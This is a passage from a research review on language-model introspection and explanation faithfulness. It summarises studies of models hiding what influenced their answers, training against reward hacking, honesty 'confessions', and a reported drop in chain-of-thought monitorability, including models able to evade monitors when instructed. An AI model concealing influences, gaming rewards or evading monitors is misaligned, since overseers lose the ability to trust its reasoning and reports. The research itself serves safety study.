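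More ordinary training gave similar results. Guo and colleagues mixed explanation training with training on chat logs, unusually warm replies, web text or blunt refusals. Each shifted the model's behaviour, and the explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old. Developers might therefore be able to ask a model about side effects of its training without making new explanation labels.

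### Can another model do just as well?

The fresh copy of Qwen began as the same model, so it wasn't a very independent comparison. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared models from different families. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict simple properties of its own outputs, such as the second character of the word it would use to complete a sentence. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the same properties of Llama's outputs. If Llama had what they call privileged access to its own behaviour, it should predict itself better than GPT-4o does after equivalent training.

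On tasks held out from training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse comparison, GPT-4o was correct about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

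Binder and colleagues also ran a similar test before *Introspective Coupling*. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

"Looking Inward" suggests that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole review or story internally before writing the first word of its reply.

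The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. Llama correctly predicted whether it would be swayed 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. For someone worried about masked influences, this failure matters more than the success at predicting second characters.

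Li and colleagues found something similar in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained Qwen3-8B and versions of Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they kept the explained model fixed, so each "self-explanation" came from a fine-tuned copy describing the original. One task was to predict what the original model would output after activation patching, and another was to predict its answer without a hint. These are the percentages of exactly correct explanations:

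| Model being explained | Model explaining it | After activation patching | Without the hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen | Llama | 54.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama | Llama | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama | Qwen | 41.7% | 33.1% |

Each model was its own best explainer on the patching task, but on the hint task Qwen explained Llama much better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues argue that the hint task still shows privileged access, because each explainer did better on its own behaviour than on the other model's.

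That comparison is some evidence against Qwen simply being easier to explain, because Llama should then also have done better on Qwen than on itself, and it didn't. But Llama's two scores differed by 3.6 points, and Llama hardly learned the task. It scored 21.0% on itself before any training, which is higher than it scored afterwards.

The hint results from both papers agree with the experiment described earlier, in which two small models had no advantage in predicting themselves. The results don't contradict Guo and colleagues, who showed that a model's explanations follow its own current behaviour, because a more capable outside model might still predict that behaviour as well or better.

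In their main experiment, Li and colleagues gave the explainer models activations from Llama-3.1-8B and asked what kind of text would produce them. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict where the activation would be strong. On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 and the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6. When they first trained a layer to translate the 8B Llama model's activations into the 70B model's format, the 70B model's score rose to 33.8.

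Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the explained model, scored 49.3, practically the same as the model itself. So any model with similar activations seems to have the advantage. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They point out that a model already works in its own internal format, while a different model has to learn to translate that format, so doing better at this task doesn't require a special ability to examine oneself.

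### The argument that models have no access

Some researchers think models can't have the self-knowledge that experiments like these test for. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no information about how it made that prediction. They conclude that its explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

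They take the argument from Sarkar (2024), who puts it more strongly in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an output $O$, the model writes the explanation $E$ by running again and predicting one token after another. To explain the mechanism, $E$ would have to refer to the parameters, activations or training data behind $O$. Sarkar argues that if the model can't draw on that information while it writes $E$, then $E$ can't reflect it. He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they claim to explain. He holds that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt makes no difference.

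Sarkar is right that a model writes an explanation by continuing to predict the next token. But when the answer and the explanation are part of one continuous text, the model has some information about how it reached the answer. As it writes each new token, its attention layers draw on activations from earlier tokens, including those that led to the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses these activations to explain the answer.

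In the tests by Guo and colleagues and by Binder and colleagues, the model explains its answer in response to a separate prompt, so it has no activations left over from answering. Its explanations still follow its current behaviour, even when every training label described another model. The lack of leftover activations doesn't prevent this, because the second run uses the same parameters as the first. The model can repeat much of the computation and report the result without any record of the first run.

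Sarkar's claim of impossibility fails for statements about what a model would do. Herrewijnen and colleagues' more cautious version fairly describes small models that haven't been trained to explain themselves. In Li and colleagues' hint task, for example, untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change only 0.4% of the time. Larger models may differ. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without explicit training, although their performance doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

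Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Using separate prompts avoids this within a single test. But learning to explain changed Qwen's decisions during training, so the labels went out of date.

They also object to tests that edit the input, because a model's output can vary from run to run and removing something as small as a comma can change it. Random variation would lower the match with both old and current behaviour, so it doesn't easily explain a closer match with current behaviour. Sensitivity to small changes is more of a problem, because deleting "Hint: A" also changes the prompt's format, and a reader could wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the suggestion.

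### Reporting behaviour and observing computation

These results are easier to interpret if we distinguish between a model reporting its behaviour and observing its computation. A model reports its behaviour when it correctly states what it does or would do. To observe its computation, it would need an internal representation of the process that produced its answer, such as a state representing "the hint changed my answer".

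Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning that a report depends on internal states and couldn't come from the input alone. They argue that this isn't enough, because a model that classifies a review's tone also uses its internal states but isn't introspecting. They therefore also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing. Self-simulation can provide privileged access without second-order computation, because the model only has to produce an answer and report a property of it.

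In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a less demanding standard for introspection. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a creative text, but accept as a minimal example a case where a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

Direct evidence that models observe their own computation is weak. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" by altering their activations, and they sometimes detected the injection. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models and added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with some word, without an injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. They couldn't reliably tell an injection from a manipulated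 prompt, even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels to no longer follow the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

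The best evidence that a model can report more than its answers comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose products for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, and the training data contained the choices but not the weights. The experiments on stating a learned rule lacked a test in which the model could have learned the rule only from fine-tuning, and this experiment comes close to being one.

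When asked in a separate prompt how much each attribute mattered, the model gave weights that correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices. For GPT-4o without this fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for people whose weights the model hadn't practised reporting.

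A weight summarises many choices, so a model can't work it out from one simulated answer. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored a fact about each person during fine-tuning and recalled it later, without observing any decision as it happened.

A model may be able to tell a user what influenced its answer without observing its own computation. Suppose a model has labelled a harsh review of a Spielberg film "positive", and a user asks how the label would change without the director's name. The model could work out both labels internally, compare them and reply that the label would change to "negative". That reply would reveal the name's influence, even if the model had no representation of how the name produced the label.

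But the user had to ask about the name. *Introspective Coupling* trains and tests each model on a single type of cue, and every question identifies the cue. If the user only asks why the review is positive, the model has to pick out the name from everything else in the review. It could simulate its answer to one edited review, but it would still need to know which edit to try.

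## Rewarding models for disclosing what influenced them

If Spielberg's name led a model to label a review positive, someone who asks only why the review is positive will learn this only if the model mentions the name unprompted. Several groups have tried to train models to do this by rewarding explanations that disclose what influenced the answer. Human-written explanations can't be the standard for this reward, because people don't know what influenced the model. Researchers instead compare the model's answers with and without a cue to see whether the cue changes them.

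### A reward for matching mention to influence

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with two kinds of edit. One inserts a random adverb or adjective, as in the inserted-word test. The other adds a line in which someone, such as the user, a friend or a teacher, favours a wrong answer.

In one example, the question is whether a bicyclist riding down the road in a helmet and black jacket is fixing his bike. Qwen answers "no". When the prompt adds that a colleague said the answer is C, Qwen switches to C, "maybe". The two answers differ, so the colleague's opinion counts as influential. In a fresh context, the model then receives the edited prompt with its answer, C, already filled in, and writes 16 explanations. A program searches each one for the word "colleague". The reward is

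$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where influence $I$ and mention $M$ are each 1 or 0, as in the Phi-CCT.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares explanations of the same answer with one another. Suppose 4 of the 16 mention the colleague. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those four score $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7$ and the other twelve score −0.6. Training makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. If all 16 omit the colleague, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

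Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the edits changed the answer. If only one edit in ten did, a model that never mentioned any edit would earn 90% of the possible reward. With balanced data, a model earns 50% whether it always mentions the edit or never does.

Balanced data also raise the Phi-CCT, which drops when few edits are influential. A model that mentions 80% of the influential edits and leaves out 80% of the others scores 0.6 on balanced data. If only 5 edits in 100 were influential, the same model would correctly mention 4 and wrongly mention 19, which would lower its score.

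The training loss applies only to the explanation. If it also applied to the answer, a model could earn more reward by changing its decisions. For example, it could follow and mention every suggestion, which would make its explanations accurate but its answers useless. Restricting the loss to the explanation removes the direct incentive to do this, though the answers can still shift indirectly.

### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

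Cheah and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on a simpler task. They told the model what they had inserted, asked whether the insertion had changed its answer, and trained it on the correct "yes" or "no". On new questions from the same datasets, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 when the inserted text was random words, and from −0.05 to 0.59 when it was a suggested answer.

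When these models explained their answers, they still left out the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic explanations or wrote that the word hadn't affected their decision. Models trained with the reward did name influential edits.

An explanation that omits an influence is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't identify it. The fine-tuning taught the model to give one-word replies to questions that already pointed out the edit, but never to raise the edit itself, which may explain the gap between detection and disclosure.

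The sizes of the gains in the paper's text don't match those in its tables. The text gives 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691 as scores for both training methods, but the tables list these scores only for the models trained with the reward. Two rows of Llama's detection scores also appear to be swapped. The model trained on random words scores 0.11 on random words and 0.62 on suggestions, while the model trained on suggestions scores 0.67 on random words and 0.27 on suggestions. Qwen's detection scores don't have this problem.

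These are the Phi-CCT scores from the tables before and after training with the reward:

| Model and training edits | New questions, same datasets | New tasks | The other kind of edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| Llama, suggested answers | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.18 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
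| Qwen, suggested answers | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.21 |

The models were trained on e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. The new tasks were ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. On these tasks, the benefit of training on random words almost disappeared. The benefit of training on suggested answers carried over fully for Qwen but only partly for Llama.

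Llama's rise from 0.05 to 0.18 is the clearest sign of transfer to the other kind of edit. According to the text, this model was trained on random words and tested on suggestions. Cheah and colleagues take the rise as a hint that the model learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure, because random words give it no fixed phrase to memorise. In the table, however, the rise belongs to the model trained on suggestions and tested on random words. In the direction they describe, the rise is only from 0.04 to 0.06, so if the table is right, their argument loses its main support. Qwen trained on random words did improve on suggestions in the new tasks, but only from 0.05 to 0.14.

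The influence of a suggested answer may be easier to report because the model can see both the colleague's answer and its own while writing its explanation. If they match and the answer is poor, the colleague's answer probably influenced the model, and an outside observer could infer that too. Random words don't provide this kind of clue. Training a second model to explain the first one's answers, as Binder and colleagues did, would help show whether the high scores require access to the model's own decision process.

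### What the reward counts as a mention

After training on suggestions, Qwen explained its answer about the bicyclist by writing that a helmet and jacket don't imply a repair. It then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward, but it masks the suggestion's influence even though it mentions the suggestion. A reader would assume that Qwen had reached its answer independently and happened to agree with the colleague, when it had answered "no" without the suggestion.

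The program also makes the opposite mistake. In another example, inserting "educated" changed Qwen's answer about whether a scene contains several people. The trained model explained that the description gives no information about the people's education level, which is what the new word added. The explanation received no reward because the program didn't count "education" as a form of "educated".

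A third explanation earned the full reward just because it contained the inserted word, "tutorially". The model had chosen the option that Remy needed to make sure some directions were accurate, but wrote in its explanation that Remy wouldn't worry about their accuracy.

Cheah and colleagues checked for some ways of gaming the reward. Explanations that correctly mentioned an edit didn't copy more of the prompt than before training. Explanations became shorter after training, especially when they didn't mention the edit. A shorter explanation is less likely to include the word by accident, but it may leave out context that a reader needs.

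### Labels that go out of date

The influence labels describe the model before training. If Qwen later stops following the colleague's suggestion, the reward still favours mentioning it, although doing so would then be misleading.

Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure, but they didn't measure the drift. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions or the original model's. If it uses the original model's, the scores would measure how well the trained model reports what used to influence it.

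*Introspective Coupling* found that explanations trained on fixed labels can still follow a model's current behaviour, but in its main experiment this required a penalty on changes in behaviour. A more direct solution, which Cheah and colleagues propose trying next, is to remeasure influence at every training step.

### Rewarding explanations that allow prediction

Rewarding a model for explanations that let someone predict its behaviour avoids the need to search them for keywords. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question and record the model's chain of thought and answer. Another language model, the simulator, reads these and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. The chain of thought passes if the prediction is right. A remark that the colleague's answer is correct should usually fail this test,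 since it suggests that the model would have given the same answer anyway.

The simulator also makes a prediction from the question and answer alone, much like the observer in the leakage-adjusted score. Cases where the reasoning changed whether the simulator's prediction was right count five times as much in training as other cases.

When a chain of thought fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

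Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone. It took two hours to reach a score that took reinforcement learning more than ten. It also barely changed the length of the reasoning, while reinforcement learning increased the average from 137 to 187 words.

One test question came from a woman who had eaten the last donut after her husband said he was saving it for the morning. The prompt asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user suggested "no". Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called it a minor matter and answered "no" without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it again answered "no", but first wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable. It said it would otherwise answer "yes" but would adjust its response to match the user's view.

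The trained model deferred as much as before, but a reader could now see it doing so. Hase and Potts intend this, because their method rewards only reasoning that makes the model's use of evidence visible and does not specify which evidence the model should use.

### What improved and what didn't transfer

Hase and Potts measure success by the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

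Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. If the model's reasoning never points to the cue, or always does, one of these rates should fall close to zero, and so should the G-mean.

On four datasets, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Instructions helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described the test to Qwen3-235B, raised that model's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

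The training used six cues, and the gains carried over to six new ones and to new subjects. After training on cued MMLU questions, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B gained 28 to 47 points on science questions, moral dilemmas and medical exam questions.

But the gains were much smaller for cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. Training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model hadn't learned to report influential cues in general, even though its training had included cues of both kinds and it had learned the training examples perfectly. Hase and Potts suspect that it handles negation badly.

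They also trained models on more varied changes to the question, such as swapping "most" for "least" or asking about different things. A language model wrote these questions, and the researchers kept those on which the tested model and the simulator disagreed. The simulator's accuracy rose by at most about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it improved because the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning, and on MMLU it didn't improve. Neither training on cues nor training on these questions helped with the other.

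Hase and Potts found a possible reason in another experiment, where they moved the cue from the original question to the edited one, so the model had to predict its response to a cue it couldn't see. The trained model guessed at random which cue to discuss. For example, it might describe how it would treat a comment marking the right answer when the edited question quoted a professor. The training therefore seems to work best when the model can tell which feature of the input needs explaining.

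That limits what the good results on new cues can show. A professor's opinion or a leaked answer key stands out in an exam question, and a model could learn to comment on anything that stands out in this way. Spielberg's name in a film review looks like ordinary content, so a model trained on conspicuous hints may not recognise it as something to disclose.

Hase and Potts train on the reasoning and the answer together, so rewarding the model for admitting an influence also rewards it for being influenced. They found that giving the informative cases more than five times the normal weight could make the model follow cues more often. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by training only on the explanation.

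### When training rewards the use of the cue

Models sometimes learn to get high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model would disclose reward hacking if it had first learned to acknowledge cues.

They started with MMLU questions where a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model hadn't mentioned the cue. They took the reasoning the model had written without the cue and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it as little as possible so that it gave the cued answer and attributed it to the cue. For questions where the cue had no effect, they kept the original reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on these texts, which covered only two types of cue.

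In the next stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that a cue pointed to. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model gained nothing by disclosing the cue. For comparison, Turpin and colleagues ran the same stage on the original model and on a model they had trained to ignore cues. These are averages for the five types of cue that weren't part of the fine-tuning:

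| Training before reinforcement learning | Influence acknowledged, before → after | Undetected hacks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% → 11% | 88% |
| Ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 99% |
| Acknowledge cues | 43% → 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. An undetected hack is a response that follows a cue without acknowledging it, so the last column is the rate of following cues multiplied by the share of those responses that don't acknowledge the cue.

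Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues produced fewer undetected hacks (2.5% of responses) than the model trained to acknowledge them (6%). Once reinforcement learning rewarded following cues, the first model started following them again and almost never mentioned it.

The rise from 43% to 94% is surprising, since the reward didn't favour disclosure. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already discusses cues in its reasoning learns to exploit them more easily by discussing them than by using them silently. But by the end of training every cue affected the answer, so a model could always mention cues without being wrong.

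To test whether the model was still more likely to mention a cue when it had influenced the answer, the researchers averaged recall and specificity, which gives 50% for guessing. This score was 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% during it, and then fell to 57% as the model began mentioning the cue almost every time. The final 94% therefore reflects a habit of mentioning cues more than an ability to report which ones influenced the answer.

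The acknowledgements also became less informative. Earlier ones often gave both the cued answer and the one the analysis supported. Later ones tended to note only that there was a hint, leaving it unclear whether the model would have answered differently without it. Turpin and colleagues counted these as acknowledgements too.

When Turpin and colleagues left three types of cue out of the reinforcement learning, the models still came to follow those cues about 70% of the time. Undetected hacks made up 15% of responses from the model trained to acknowledge cues, compared with 63% from the original model. However, the held-out cues resemble the training cues, and the researchers expect the method to work less well for complex or unusual hacks that the model would be unlikely to describe.

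Hase and Potts found that their method raised GPT-OSS-120B's G-mean on MMLU by 27 points, while verbalisation training raised it by 5. Their comparison covers only fine-tuning, but Turpin and colleagues designed verbalisation training for the stage after it, when a flawed reward encourages the model to exploit cues.

### Separate rewards for answers and confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) separate the reward for disclosure from the reward for the task. The model answers as usual and then, when asked, writes a confession that reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut.

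They trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations unlike those in training. When its answer hid a shortcoming, the confession often admitted it, and training improved this modestly. But a confession concerns breaches of instructions, and many hidden influences aren't breaches. If Spielberg's name makes the model more likely to label a review "positive", the model could truthfully report that it had followed every instruction without mentioning the name.

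### Pressure towards silence

Penalising a model for misbehaviour it discloses can teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Turpin and colleagues therefore advise against training a model directly against a monitor of its chain of thought.

Developers can create this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the language models that graded transcripts could see the chain of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI had earlier found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't meaningfully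 reduce monitorability.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models in the model card for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests in the system card that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

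A decline like this could occur even if no grader had ever seen the model's reasoning, let alone penalised disclosure, because a more capable model may need to write less down, which would leave a monitor with less to read. OpenAI's earlier work found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that a smaller model with more reasoning could match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor.

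## Whether explanations predict behaviour on edited inputs

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model would do if the input changed. If the explanation for a patient's high-risk rating is her age, the reader should be less confident that the model would give a younger patient the same rating. Hase and Potts used this idea as a training reward, but researchers can also use it to evaluate explanations from models without that training.

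In this test of simulatability, a predictor (usually another language model) sees a question, the model's answer and a related question. It guesses the model's answer to the related question twice, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The predictor sees the original answer both times, so an explanation can't score well just by revealing that answer, the problem that leakage adjustment addressed.

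### How many errors the explanation repairs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in the predictor's accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 related questions right without explanations and 79 right with them. The raw gain is 9 points, but the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%, because the predictor made 30 errors without explanations and makes 9 fewer with them. A rise from 90 to 93 would also give 30%, so the score can be used to compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict.

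The 9 is a net figure. The explanations might, for example, have corrected 15 errors and caused 6 new ones. Explanations can therefore help the predictor on average and still mask what drives the model's behaviour in particular cases.

The result also depends on the choice of related questions. If they differ too much from the original, the predictor needs information that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor mostly needs to know what weight the model would give for the bill.

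They therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. The records came from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers. The 18 models being explained included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five models acted as predictors, some of them also among the 18.

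Overall, every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour on edited inputs. The raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for the user. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations had no measurable benefit or made predictions worse. Explanations from larger Qwen 3 models helped more, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size.

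No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling by sampling many answers and always predicting the most common one. For Qwen3-32B, the ceiling was 77.8% and the actual gain was 35.6%; for Gemma 3 27B, they were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between the actual gain and 100% in both models.

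### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once.

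In one of the moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Under the stated principle, the car would continue both times, so the explanation misled the predictors and masked the apparent influence of gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

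Hidden social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases, though. In the income task, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make a misleading explanation more likely. Changing their education did, by a factor of 1.4 according to the paper's text or 1.6 according to a figure. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

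### Another model's explanation helps almost as much

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Models being explained | Their own explanations | Explanations by other models |
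| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Reasoning models could have drawn on their written reasoning to explain themselves, but the Gemma models, which don't write any, also had an advantage.

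The right-hand column seems more important for interpreting the overall result. A model with no information about how another model reached its answer could still produce 88% to 95% of the gain. Any capable model that saw the question and answer could therefore have supplied most of what the predictors learned by writing a good reason for the answer.

The remaining advantage is real, but it may not depend on access that only the model has. The outside explainers hadn't studied the model they were explaining. In *Would this change your answer?*, after two small models were trained on the same data, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so similar training might remove the advantage here too.

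### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?* also moves away from questions that researchers chose in advance. Its pipeline, CHIVE, searches transcripts for strange behaviour and then identifies its cause.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behaviour in a single response. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses after each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge then scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

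In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function "randomNum(max, min)". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, as though "max" were an upper limit. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. With a comment correctly describing what the parameters did, it was still 73%.

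The agent's explanations can be incomplete or wrong, so the researchers use the experimental results to decide what is true. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and leave out results in between. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the agent had thought worth testing.

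CHIVE can also expose masking without a planted cue. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and reasoned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. This example is hand-picked, and the researchers haven't measured how common such cases are.

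### Predictors that could read the activations

The researchers used these claims to test whether tools that read a model's activations help to explain its behaviour. One predictor saw only the transcript. The others could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural language autoencoder, the method that describes activations in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features. These are the AUC scores for predicting changes in Gemma 3 27B's behaviour, where guessing gives 0.5:

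| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, either here or when the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-8B.

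The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The researchers checked 479 claims in which the edit mattered, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only three. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

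Descriptions of activations can mislead a predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

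The predictors could only read the activations. The researchers ruled out steering and activation patching because those methods come close to running the experiment being predicted. No one knows how well a perfect predictor could do. In their summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers still consider the tools useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as what a model believed about its situation, but they advise treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive only.

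### Training on the experiments

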